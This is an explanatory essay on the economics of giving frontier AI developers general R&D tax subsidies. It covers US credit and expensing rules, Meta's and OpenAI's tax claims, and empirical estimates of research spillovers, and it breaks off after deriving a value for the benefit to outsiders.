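# Should Frontier AI Development Receive General R&D Tax Subsidies?

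## Research subsidies and the economic test for them

A research subsidy is public money, or tax that a government gives up, to support work that produces new knowledge or products. Most rich countries subsidize business research by charging companies less tax when they spend on it. The usual reason is that research benefits people who did not pay for it, so companies would do too little of it without support. Most of this tax support is general, meaning it is open to all qualifying research, whatever its subject or purpose.

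Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Companies developing frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can claim the same tax support in the United States as a drug maker or a car maker. Critics object that frontier AI also puts other people at risk, and that private investors would pay for it anyway. Judging these objections requires a little tax arithmetic and one formula.

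### What frontier AI development costs

Developers train a model by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well on very large amounts of data. The researchers who design this process earn high salaries, but computing usually costs more. Using press reports of company projections, the research group Epoch AI made a rough estimate that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025. Of that, $4.1 billion went to computing for research, $2.7 billion to computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. The pattern is clearer in the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Research computing made up about 45 percent of MiniMax's expenses and staff 15 percent,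 while at Z.ai the shares were about 59 and 23 percent.

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including both research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Only a small part of developers' spending on research computing goes to the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at about 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing that year, including about $500 million on final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. So most spending on research computing funds exploration,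 which is at least the kind of activity that research subsidies exist to encourage.

### Expensing and credits

Tax systems support research in two main ways, and people debating AI often fail to distinguish them. Expensing lets a company deduct the full cost of research from its taxable profit in the year it spends the money, instead of over several years. A credit reduces the company's tax bill by a share of what it spent.

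Without any tax, a company that spends $100 on research and receives $110 a year later earns a 10 percent return. Suppose profits are instead taxed at 21 percent, the US corporate rate, with expensing. The company deducts the $100 at once, which saves it $21 in tax, so the research costs it $79. A year later it pays 21 percent of the $110, or $23.10, and keeps $86.90. That is 1.10 times $79, so the return is still 10 percent. In effect, the government bears 21 percent of the project's cost and takes 21 percent of the proceeds.

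This result depends entirely on when the company takes the deduction. If it can deduct its $100 only when the money comes in, it invests the full $100 now, pays $2.10 in tax on its $10 profit a year later, and earns 7.9 percent after tax.

If the company also receives a $10 credit, US rules require it to reduce its deduction by the same amount, to $90. The smaller deduction costs it $2.10, so the credit is worth $7.90. The net cost of the research falls from $79 to $71.10, and the $86.90 the company gets back is now a return of about 22 percent.

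Expensing leaves a project's rate of return unchanged, while a credit raises it. With the credit, research that costs $100 and brings back only $99 loses money before tax but yields 10 percent after tax, so a company that requires a 10 percent return will go ahead with it. Expensing alone never makes a project profitable after tax if it loses money before tax.

Official estimates show the same contrast. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), calculated the effective tax rate on a new research investment financed by shareholders. Without special treatment, the rate is 27.2 percent, including shareholders' taxes on dividends and gains. Expensing cuts the company's own rate to zero, leaving 7.8 percent at the shareholder level. Adding the credit turns the tax into a subsidy, with an overall rate of minus 30.3 percent.

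Whether expensing is a subsidy depends on the comparison. It is a tax break relative to the ordinary income tax rule, under which a company deducts the cost of a long-lived asset gradually. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation counts it as one, at $104.1 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, compared with $188.9 billion for the research credit. Relative to having no corporate tax, expensing is neutral unless the company borrows, in which case it can deduct the interest as well. With a typical share of debt, the Congressional Research Service puts the effective tax rate on research at minus 47.2 percent. Expensing also does little to favor research over other investment, since most equipment, including the chips and servers in data centers, gets the same treatment under the name bonus depreciation. An argument against subsidizing frontier AI therefore applies most directly to the credit.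 Denying AI companies expensing too would tax their research relative to most other investment, which requires a stronger case.

The example assumes a company with enough profit to use its tax breaks. A company that makes a loss cannot use a deduction or credit right away. It can generally carry an unused credit forward for up to 20 years, but a credit used years later is worth less.

### The US rules, and which AI costs they cover

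Companies can choose between two versions of the research credit in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Credit for increasing research activities*. The regular credit is 20 percent of research spending above a base amount. The base must be at least half of current research spending, and nearly all companies are subject to that minimum, so the credit usually equals 10 percent of current research spending, as in the example above.

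The alternative is a credit of 14 percent on spending above half of the company's average over the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents now but raises the average in each of the next three years, which reduces the credit by about 2.3 cents each year. The Congressional Research Service puts the effective rate of this version, also lower than its stated rate, at about 8 percent, and the average across both versions at 8.2 percent. The credit can be a larger share of a fast-growing company's total spending. A developer whose qualifying spending triples every year receives nearly 13 percent of its current qualifying spending, because its past average is low.

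The deduction has changed more than the credit. From 1954, US companies could deduct research costs immediately, while they deducted the cost of a machine over several years (Conversable Economist blog). The 2017 tax law required them to spread the deduction for research over five years, starting in 2022. They could deduct only 10 percent of the cost in the first year (Cowx, Lester and Nessa 2025, *Bad breaks*). At a 10 percent discount rate, this change reduced the value of the deduction for $100 of research from $21 to about $16.70.

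In July 2025, Congress restored the full and immediate deduction for domestic research in tax years that begin after December 31, 2024. The new rule is section 174A, which Counsel Stack's *Domestic research or experimental expenditures* reproduces. Companies may also deduct any remaining costs from 2022–2024, either at once or over two years. They must still write off research abroad over 15 years.

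An AI developer's spending fits the rules for the deduction quite well. Software development counts as research expenditure under section 174A, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025), and building a model is largely software work. Buying chips does not count, but the depreciation on them does, according to PolicyRisk, a site that annotates the tax code.

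The credit is narrower, covering researchers' wages, supplies, 65 percent of most payments to outside contractors, and the rental of computers for research. It excludes any property that a company depreciates, so a developer that trains models on its own chips gets no credit for buying them. It also excludes research abroad, research that someone else pays for, routine data collection, and work on a product after commercial production has begun. Computing that serves paying customers is deductible as an ordinary business cost but does not count as research.

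Rented computing can be a frontier developer's largest research cost, but it may not qualify for the credit. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing in 2024, so it rented nearly all of what that year's research used. Treasury regulations from 1989 allow a credit for rented computers only if someone else owns and operates them, they are located off the company's premises, and the company is not their primary user. The drafters had in mind mainframes that many customers shared by the hour. A developer that reserves an entire cluster in another firm's data center neither owns nor houses the machines, but it may well be their primary user. *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, an article in The Tax Adviser, adds that the regulations never defined "primary user", and that with cloud services it is hard to say what "the computer" is. OpenAI asked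 the Treasury in June 2026 to update the rule, and a column in Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), supported the request.

None of these tests depends on how the research affects anyone outside the company, so work that makes AI systems more powerful must meet the same criteria as work that makes them less likely to cause harm.

### The test: benefits to others minus harms to others

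A company decides how much research to do based on its private return, which is what the research yields to the company. The social return is what the research yields to everyone, including the company. The two differ because research affects outsiders.

Some of those effects are good, such as spillovers, which are benefits of research that go to people or firms other than the one that paid for it. Denain and Wu describe a plausible spillover in AI, where a follower can skip many of the costly experiments a leading developer ran to learn which ideas work, though their data on three companies were too thin to show how much this happens. Other effects are negative externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision, as when a factory pollutes a river. Business stealing is a special case in which an innovator takes profit from rivals. That profit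 is a gain to the innovator but not to society, because it only moves from one firm to another.

Suppose that one extra dollar of research brings others benefits worth *b* and harms worth *h*, and brings the company itself *p*, all in today's money. The company starts with its best projects and works down the list. Without a subsidy it stops when the last dollar only just pays for itself, at *p* = 1. For society as a whole, that dollar yields *p* + *b* − *h*, so research should continue until *p* + *b* − *h* = 1. A subsidy of *s* per dollar moves the company's stopping point to *p* + *s* = 1. The company then stops where society would want it to if

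*s* = *b* − *h*

If an extra dollar of research gives others 30 cents of benefit and 10 cents of harm, the ideal subsidy *s* is 20 cents. With 10 cents of benefit and 40 cents of harm, *s* is minus 30 cents, which is a tax. These are the benefits and harms of the next dollar of research, not of the technology as a whole. AI could do enormous good in total and still not warrant a subsidy if the next dollar mostly speeds up a race between companies for the same customers. The harm term *h* excludes harm that the developer already pays for, for instance through court damages.

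The Congressional Research Service applies the same logic to research in general, and concludes that the present credit is too low because the benefits to others are large. The negative effect it discusses is rivalry, in which competitors together spend too much racing to the same discovery. Critics of frontier AI worry mostly about harm from the systems themselves. The formula can include both effects, but an estimate of *b* − *h* for all industries may be of little use for an industry with an unusual *h*. A general subsidy pays everyone the same rate, so at best that rate is right on average.

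The formula also needs two corrections before it can guide policy. It must account for the taxes that fund the subsidy, which discourage some useful work and investment. It must also account for additionality, the extent to which the subsidy causes research that would not have happened otherwise, because the subsidy does good only through that research.

A hypothetical example shows how much these corrections can matter. A company would spend $100 million on research without help, and a 10 percent credit raises that to $108 million. The credit costs the government $10.8 million. If each dollar of tax costs the rest of the economy 25 cents, the loss is $2.7 million. The extra $8 million of research brings outsiders a net 40 cents per dollar, or $3.2 million. But the added projects lose an average of 5 cents per dollar in private returns, or $0.4 million, which is why the company would not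 have done them without the credit. The country ends up only $0.1 million ahead. If the credit had raised spending to only $102 million, the country would have lost $1.85 million, even though each added dollar of research was just as valuable.

Additionality can be low even when research spending rises. Wages made up about 70 percent of the costs companies claimed under the credit in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service warns that some of the credit may raise researchers' pay for the same work.

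Low additionality weakens the case for a subsidy, but also part of the case against it. If all frontier AI research would happen without the credit, the credit wastes public money but makes nobody less safe. Critics who say the credit has no effect on research therefore weaken their own argument that it speeds up something dangerous. If supporters show that the credit does produce more AI research, *h* matters more.

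Most of the disagreement about frontier AI is therefore about three quantities. The size of *b* depends on how much of the value of new AI research reaches people other than the developer, and how much of that value the next dollar adds. The size of *h* depends on accidents, misuse and other damage that developers do not pay for, much of which is in the future and very hard to price. Additionality depends on how much less research developers would do without tax support, when private money already funds billions of dollars of computing a quarter.

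## Research tax support that AI developers claim today

Meta, which develops its own AI models, recorded $2.8 billion of current federal income tax for 2025, down from $9.6 billion for 2024. Its pre-tax profit grew from $70.7 billion to $85.9 billion over the same period. Press reports on the tax breaks that reduced its tax tend to combine the research credit, expensing and bonus depreciation, but readers can roughly separate them using Meta's accounts.

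### Three tax breaks in Meta's accounts

Meta reported $3.9 billion in research credits for 2025 in the *Income Taxes* note of that year's annual report. The note gives credits for earlier years only as shares of pretax profit, which work out to about $2.0 billion for 2024 and $0.7 billion for 2023. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group, compared the 2025 figure with the $22 billion that the corporate research credit cost the government that fiscal year. Meta's credits equaled about a sixth of that amount.

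The note also shows the effect of expensing. Because the 2017 law made companies spread their research deductions over several years, Meta ended 2024 with $16.7 billion of future tax savings on its books for research it had already paid for. Congress then let companies deduct the remaining costs early, and a year later only $4.1 billion of those savings remained. Meta would have received most of the $12.6 billion difference within a few years anyway, so it can't be compared directly with the much smaller credit. If the savings came two years early on average, the gain at a 10 percent discount rate would be about $2.2 billion. Meta could not use all its deductions in 2025 and carried $16.35 billion of federal losses into later years.

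Bonus depreciation also mostly postpones tax. Meta writes off its assets faster for tax purposes than in its accounts, and the tax it has put off this way rose from $11.0 billion to $15.9 billion during 2025. These figures cover all its equipment and do not separate out AI chips. *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026) reports that three senators led by Elizabeth Warren wrote to Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's owner Alphabet in September 2026 to ask how much they had deducted for AI and data centers under the 2025 tax law. Their letters focused on equipment write-offs, and a later Senate letter to Meta dealt with the research credit.

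Of the three, Meta keeps only the credit permanently, if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts its claims. Meta's credit has also grown far faster than Alphabet's, which the *Income Taxes* note in Alphabet's 2025 accounts reports for the same years.

| Federal research credit | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $0.7 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Meta, share of pretax profit | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
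| Alphabet | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Alphabet, share of pretax profit | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

### The minimum tax and Notice 2026-7

The largest research tax break that Meta has booked recently came from a change to the corporate alternative minimum tax, not from a credit. The minimum tax requires very large companies to pay at least 15 percent of the profit they report to shareholders.

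Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million to shareholders and has $60 million of old research costs that it has not yet deducted for tax purposes. Under the ordinary 21 percent tax, it owes $8.4 million on the remaining $40 million. But it already subtracted those costs from the profits it reported to shareholders in earlier years, so the 15 percent minimum tax applies to the full $100 million and the company pays $15 million. If it can also deduct the old costs when calculating the minimum tax, the minimum falls to $6 million and the company pays the ordinary tax of $8.4 million.

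Meta expected to be in this position when the 2025 law passed, and took a $15.93 billion charge, of which $14.03 billion was a write-down of federal tax savings it no longer expected to use. Companies lobbied the Treasury for relief. *Warren, Beyer, Lawmakers Warn Treasury Against Delivering Retroactive Tax Break* (2025), from Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, summarizes a December 2025 letter in which Democratic lawmakers and Senator Bernie Sanders objected. They argued that a deduction for research done years ago cannot encourage anything, and quoted the conservative American Enterprise Institute making the same point. They also cited an estimate that the retroactive deductions would be worth $67 billion to companies in 2026.

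The Treasury granted relief on February 18, 2026, in Notice 2026-7. Meta (2026) booked an $8.03 billion benefit from it in the first quarter, which lowered its tax rate for the quarter by 37 percentage points, to minus 23 percent. Gioino (2026), in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*, calculated that the rate for the first nine months of the year would have been about 17 percent without the notice. In May the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the Treasury, in *Recommendations for Items to be Included on the 2026–2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026), to write similar rules into formal regulations.

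The lawmakers were right that the relief did not prompt the research it covered, since that research had already happened. The relief leaves companies with more cash, and Meta says it needs to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over the next several years. But unrestricted cash is a weak incentive for research, because the company can spend it on anything.

### Meta's "pilot models"

On September 30, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Meta was claiming the research credit for chips in its AI data centers. The report relied on securities filings and four people with knowledge of the company's operations, according to Dina (2026), in *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments*. For tax purposes, Meta classes these data centers as "pilot models", in effect experiments that could fail, and counts the chips it buys from Nvidia and others as supplies for the experiment. It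 reportedly began doing so two years earlier, and labels chips for AI data centers differently from those for ordinary ones. One of the four people said that some of Meta's finance staff doubted the IRS would accept the approach. Meta's auditor, EY, approved it and has since pitched it to other companies.

How chips are labeled matters because the research credit covers supplies but not depreciable property, which normally includes chips. Meta gains little from the deduction because it already gets bonus depreciation. Its main gain is the credit, worth a net $7.90 per $100 of chips at the usual rate.

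Meta does not disclose in its filings how much of its credit comes from data centers, but the growth in the total gives a hint. If the credit pays 10 cents per dollar of research, Meta had about $7 billion of qualifying spending in 2023 and $39 billion in 2025. The alternative version of the credit pays fast-growing claimants more, but at most 14 cents per dollar, which would still put the 2025 figure at $28 billion or more. Hiring is unlikely to explain even a fourfold rise in two years. A new way of treating chips would easily explain it and fits the timing.

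Meta's reserve for disputed taxes is harder to interpret. It consists of tax savings that the company has claimed but might have to give back, and it grew from $11.7 billion at the end of 2023 to $16.45 billion at the end of 2025. Dina, following the *Times*, puts it at $18.74 billion, up 45 percent in two years. Meta names uncertainty over its research credits as the first reason for the reserve. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also each report research credits of over $1 billion a year, but none of them flags the credit as a risk.

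But the reserve also covers transfer pricing, meaning the prices that Meta's American and foreign companies charge one another. In September 2025 the IRS demanded another $15.89 billion for 2017 to 2019, mostly over transfer pricing, so a large part of the reserve may be unrelated to data centers. The amounts Meta added each year for claims made in that same year are more informative. They rose from $1.2 billion in 2023 to $2.9 billion in 2024, when Meta reportedly started claiming the chips, and stayed there in 2025. Even these amounts don't isolate the data centers, and setting money aside doesn't mean Meta admits a claim is wrong.

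Seven Democratic senators, including Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on October 13. They asked how much of each year's credit went to microchips, computing equipment and other data center materials, and requested an answer by the end of the month. According to Gioino, they called the credit useful for cutting-edge research but wrote, "Subsidizing your A.I. data center build is not close to meeting this standard." They also said the practice violates "the spirit and, potentially, the letter" of federal law, according to Common Dreams' *Meta Under Fire for Exploiting Tax Credit to Save Billions* (2026). *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny* (Wu, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group in the House shared the concern.

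Meta argues that the facilities require real experimentation. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company had invested $200 billion in research and development over five years and, like others investing on that scale, uses incentives that Congress established decades ago. Meta declined to tell the *Times* what made the data centers experimental.

The defense is probably partly right. Working out how to power, cool and connect a cluster larger than any built before can involve real uncertainty, and some of that work may well be research. The argument seems weaker for the chips, which Nvidia has already developed and sells to many customers. ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, published on the day of the *Times* report, objects that the credit should not subsidize whatever equipment a technology company needs for its business. It adds that Meta is already in a long dispute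 with the IRS over whether more than $4 billion of Zuckerberg's pay counts as research spending, on the theory that he invented new Facebook features.

As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have publicly answered the senators, and the IRS does not appear to have published a ruling on the data centers. The IRS can still examine Meta's tax returns for 2020 and later, so it could challenge any of the data center claims.

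### OpenAI's rented computers

Meta mostly has to explain why chips it owns should count toward the research tax credit. OpenAI rents computing, and its June 2026 request to the Treasury is about the "primary user" rule, which may deny the credit for computing that a developer reserves for itself.

The law professor Andrew Leahey defended the request in the Bloomberg Tax column. The rule exists to stop a company from moving its own computer off-site and renting it back to collect the credit. If other customers also used the machine, the rental was probably genuine. Leahey argues that this reasoning made sense for a single identifiable computer, but that cloud customers buy capacity and may need it to themselves for security or performance. In his view, exclusive use is therefore weak evidence of who really owns the hardware.

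Leahey would instead presume that a rental is genuine if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the customer's premises and bears the burdens of ownership. The IRS could still deny the credit if, for example, the customer bore the risk of the chips losing value. This test would matter a lot in AI, where chips can lose value quickly and developers sign very large commitments in advance. A contract that obliges a developer to pay for most of a cluster's useful life leaves the provider with little of that risk, even though the provider holds title.

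The argument is persuasive as a reading of the credit's purpose, since a developer's experiments are still experiments when nobody else uses the same chips. But whether the new rule would be good policy depends on how much research it would prompt that wouldn't have happened anyway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), citing a *Financial Times* report, puts OpenAI's research and development spending for 2025 at more than $19 billion. Every $10 billion of rented computing that newly qualified would earn roughly $1 billion in credits, even if OpenAI had already committed to rent it. The chips' owner could also still claim bonus depreciation, so the same hardware would receive two kinds of support.

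The Treasury does not appear to have responded publicly. In October 2025, OpenAI had separately suggested that the administration work with Congress to extend a 35 percent credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). That credit subsidizes building facilities, whether or not they are used for research.

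### Credits that labs cannot use yet

Even if the Treasury agrees, OpenAI may have to wait for the money, since a company without taxable profit can only carry its credits forward. At a 10 percent discount rate, a $10 credit is worth $6.20 today if the company uses it in five years and $3.90 if it uses it in ten. The company may also never become profitable enough to use the credit.

OpenAI spent more than $34 billion in 2025, and its net loss grew eightfold. If half of its research spending had qualified, it would have earned close to $1 billion of credits that year, but it probably had no tax to offset with them. Its actual tax position is not public because it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The listing is now expected in 2027, according to *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026).

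Anthropic's headline figures leave it unclear whether the company owes income tax. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion from the company's October 2026 prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that almost all of the loss came from a rise in the company's own value, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. A revaluation like this is ordinarily not deductible, so a company can report a large loss to shareholders and still owe tax. Conversely, a company that is earning money can have no taxable income if it deducts research and equipment costs immediately.

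Fundraising can also limit a company's use of its old losses and credits. If more than half of its stock changes hands within three years, tax law may cap how much it can use each year, and some may expire unused. Meta warns investors about this rule in its tax note, but it is probably a bigger concern for a young lab that keeps selling large stakes to new investors.

Even very profitable companies never use some of their credits. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $771 million of unused federal research credits and $6.4 billion of unused California ones, and it expects never to use most of either. Another dollar of California credit is worth close to nothing to a company with such a backlog there.

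The federal credit is open to everyone on the same terms, but it is worth the most to companies that already make large taxable profits. Meta can count on the full value if its claims hold up, while the value to a lab with losses is uncertain. If the lab later becomes profitable, the government will be paying for research that ended years before. The lab may have counted on that money when it planned the research, but a payment so distant and uncertain probably did not change its plans much.

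### From salaries to chips

Wages made up most of the claims for the research credit in 2014, but AI developers' tax support is starting to depend on their spending on computing. Bonus depreciation already applies to equipment. If the reporting on Meta is right, chips also account for much of the growth in its research credit, the largest claimed by any listed company. OpenAI's request would extend the credit to rented chips.

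The credit could become much more expensive if the IRS accepts the "pilot model" argument and other companies copy it. Then $100 billion of chip purchases would generate roughly $10 billion in credits, nearly half of what the whole corporate credit cost in fiscal 2025. Some members of Congress have proposed limiting tax breaks for data centers, partly because of sums like these.

Subsidizing chips rather than wages may change who benefits. When chips are scarce, helping developers buy more of them can push up the price, so part of the subsidy goes to the chipmaker, just as a wage subsidy can raise researchers' pay. But researchers who change jobs take what they have learned to their next employer. With chips, any benefit to outsiders has to come from the experiments that developers run on them.

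## The case for support: research benefits people who did not pay for it

Economists who favor research subsidies mostly base their case on *b*, the benefit of an extra dollar of research to outsiders. They think *b* is large for research in general and have tried to measure it in several different ways. Their estimates cover whole economies or thousands of companies, and none is specific to frontier AI. These estimates are still the main evidence for the general subsidy that AI developers claim.

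### Why the benefits escape the company

Any number of factories can use the same design at once, unlike a machine, which can serve only one factory at a time. People can also go on using a discovery indefinitely after a company has paid once to make it. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) gives the example of calculus, which dates from the 17th century and is still in use.

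Research benefits people who did not pay for it in three ways. Competitors copy new ideas, as other manufacturers did with Henry Ford's assembly line. Customers gain because a business that buys a better computer expects it to be worth more than its price, and competition between sellers lowers that price further. Discoveries also make later research more productive. Smartphones made mobile payments and ride-sharing possible, and most of the profit from those businesses went to companies that had not paid to develop the phone. Nearly all of the benefit of basic science comes through later work, sometimes decades later and in an unrelated field. For example, Einstein's general relativity turned out to be essential for satellite navigation.

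Patents let inventors charge for some of these benefits, but they expire, and a rival can often learn a lot from a product without infringing its patents.

In principle, companies could also be doing too much research. One reason is business stealing. A firm that learns to make a machine slightly more cheaply than its competitors may take over the whole market and earn a fortune, while its customers save only a little. Rivals in a research race also duplicate each other's work, and early discoveries may use up the easy ideas and leave harder problems for later researchers. Theory can't settle whether these effects are larger than the benefits research brings to others.

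### Separating spillovers from business stealing

A company's research can help other companies learn (spillovers) and can also take sales from its competitors (business stealing). In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured the two effects separately in a sample of 705 listed US companies from the early 1980s to 2001. They could do this because some companies patent in the same fields but sell to different customers, so they can learn from each other's research without losing sales to it, while others sell to the same customers but use different technologies, so they lose sales when the other innovates and learn little from it.

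The economists measured how close two companies are in technology by comparing how each company's patents were divided among several hundred technology classes. Companies with the same division score 1, and companies with no class in common score 0. A company with half its patents in batteries and half in motors scores 0.71 against a company that patents only batteries. If the battery company has accumulated $10 billion of research, it adds $7.1 billion to the pool of related research that the other company could learn from. The economists measured closeness in product markets the same way, using each company's sales across industries, and built a separate pool of research by rivals.

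Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. When the pool of related research was 10 percent larger, a company's market value relative to its assets was about 3 percent higher, and it produced about 2.4 percent more with the same inputs. When the pool of rivals' research was 10 percent larger, a company's market value was about 0.9 percent lower, with no clear change in productivity. This is roughly what one would expect if companies lose customers to rivals that do more research but do not become less efficient themselves.

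This correlation could be misleading. If a field becomes promising, every company in it may spend more on research and also become more valuable, even if none of them learns anything from the others. Both teams therefore used changes in state and federal research tax credits, which alter the cost of research for reasons that have little to do with a field's prospects. When Lucking and colleagues used only the differences in research explained by these tax changes, the effect of related research on market value fell by about two-thirds and was only weakly significant. The effect on productivity held up and grew slightly. Their estimate of the social return uses the productivity effect, so the weaker result for market value matters less than it might seem to.

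They calculated the annual return to an extra dollar of research as follows:

Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 percent

The median company has $2.345 of sales for each dollar of accumulated research. A 1 percent increase in its own research raises its output by 0.015 percent, and a 1 percent increase in related research elsewhere raises it by 0.231 percent. The 0.043 represents output taken from rivals. It is half of the estimated effect on rivals' market value, because the economists attribute the other half to lower prices by assumption.

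A dollar of research brings the company that pays for it about 3.5 cents a year of new output and 10.1 cents taken from rivals. Other companies with related technology gain 54.2 cents. The gains taken from rivals make up about three-quarters of the private return, so critics who describe much corporate research as a race for market share have a point. But the spillovers to other companies would have to be less than a fifth of their estimated size before the private return exceeded the social one.

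The calculation assumes that all companies are the same size and have the same links to one another, so the decimals are not reliable. The ratio between the two returns, a little over four to one, is also less certain than it looks. Using the earlier data, Bloom and colleagues found a social return of 55 percent and a private return of 21 percent, a ratio of about 2.7. The ratio rose mainly because the estimated private return fell. The social return barely changed, and Lucking and colleagues found that it was about the same in 2015 as in 1985. Spillovers temporarily looked larger, and business stealing smaller, around the dot-com boom.

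### The return to all research at once

Regressions like these measure spillovers only where economists look for them. If a discovery at a chemical company eventually helps a hospital with no patents, the estimate omits the hospital's gain. Researchers can trace a single technology more closely in a case study, but they rarely write case studies of failures. In 1958, Griliches calculated that research on hybrid corn had returned at least $7 for every $1 spent.

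Jones and Summers avoid both problems by comparing all US research, including the failures, with all growth in income per person. They imagine that the country stops research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year of research spending, but it reaches every later level of income a year late. If research is responsible for all growth, income is lower by one year's growth in every future year. The ratio of benefits to costs is therefore

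(*g* / *r*) / (*x* / *y*)

where *g* is the growth rate, *r* is the discount rate and *x* / *y* is research spending as a share of national income. With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and research at 2.7 percent of income, each dollar of research brings $13.30 of benefits in today's money. Business stealing and duplication need no separate estimate. Sales that move from one company to another add nothing to national income, and the costs include everything spent on duplicated work.

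The weak point is the assumption that research causes all growth immediately and at no further cost. Jones and Summers relax it in several ways:

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 | 67% |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 | 20% |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 | 11% |
| Net business investment counts as a cost | $5.30 | 27% |
| All investment that raises capital per person counts as a cost | $4.00 | 20% |

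The adjustment for investment matters because many ideas, such as a better chip design, are useless until someone builds them into equipment. US businesses' net investment has averaged 4.0 percent of national income, so adding it to research brings the total cost to 6.7 percent and the ratio to 5.3.

Other adjustments raise the ratio. Official statistics may overstate inflation, and so understate growth, because new and better products are hard to account for. National income also leaves out most of the value of longer lives, although health accounts for about 30 percent of US research spending. Jones and Summers conservatively estimate about $5 of benefit per $1, and think $10 or even $20 is plausible. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives a range of £5 to £20 per £1, but this is so close to Jones and Summers's range that it may not be independent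 evidence.

### Public research may spill over more than private research

The most important recent estimates concern research that governments fund directly. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, searched the postwar budgets of five US agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health, for changes in research funding that were hard to predict and had little to do with the state of the economy. They then tracked business productivity after those changes. They estimate that research outside defense returns 140 to 210 percent a year, a range they kept in a December 2025 revision. For defense research, they found no measurable effect on productivity within 15 years.

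In a follow-up paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) argue that a return of 140 percent or more is compatible with Jones and Summers's 67 percent, because the latter is an average over all research. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, sets out the arithmetic. Private research has made up about 54 percent of the postwar total, defense research 26 percent and other public research 20 percent. If their returns are 55, 25 and 175 percent respectively, the average is 71 percent. This check is useful but not very demanding, because the 67 percent is Jones and Summers's baseline, which assumes that benefits arrive at once. A delay of 6.5 years would reduce it to 20 percent.

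Public research probably spills over more than private research, since governments fund relatively more basic research, which companies avoid because they can't keep most of the benefits. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite a 2024 study by Dyèvre, which traced patents and found spillovers from publicly funded research two to three times as large as those from private research. But Kantor and Whalley studied the companies that did research for NASA's Moon program and found no lasting productivity spillovers to nearby firms, though their method would miss benefits that spread nationally.

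Some of the benefits also go abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues estimate in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that the worldwide return to US public research outside defense is about twice the domestic return. A government that counts only benefits to its own residents would therefore support less research than would be best for the world.

A tax credit pays for research that companies choose, which on these figures returns 55 percent a year to society. That is a very high return, but it doesn't show that a credit is the best use of the money, since spending it on grants for basic science might do more good.

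### A rate of return is not a ratio of benefits to costs

These estimates measure different things, though people often quote them side by side as if they were comparable. Lucking and colleagues do something similar when they conclude that each $1 of research yields $4 of social benefit. The $4 figure comes from dividing the social return (57.7 percent) by the private return (13.6 percent), not from comparing benefits with costs.

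The ratio of benefits to costs depends on both the annual return and how long the benefits last. Suppose a dollar of research yields 57.7 cents in the first year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. If the yield never declines, the benefits are worth about $11.50 today. If it shrinks by 15 percent a year as the knowledge becomes obsolete, they are worth about $2.90. A company's advantage usually fades as others catch up, but Griliches argued that knowledge loses its value to society much more slowly, and perhaps not at all.

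In the table above, research that takes 20 years to pay off produces nearly as much benefit per dollar of cost as research that requires business investment ($4.90 against $5.30), but its annual return is less than half as high.

### From 5 to 1 to a value for *b*

By Jones and Summers's cautious estimate, a dollar of research yields $5 in total, including what goes to the company that paid for it. In the terms of the economic test, *p* + *b* = 5. This figure already subtracts harms that lower national income but does not count other harms. Without a subsidy, *p* = 1 for the company's last dollar, so *b* = 4.

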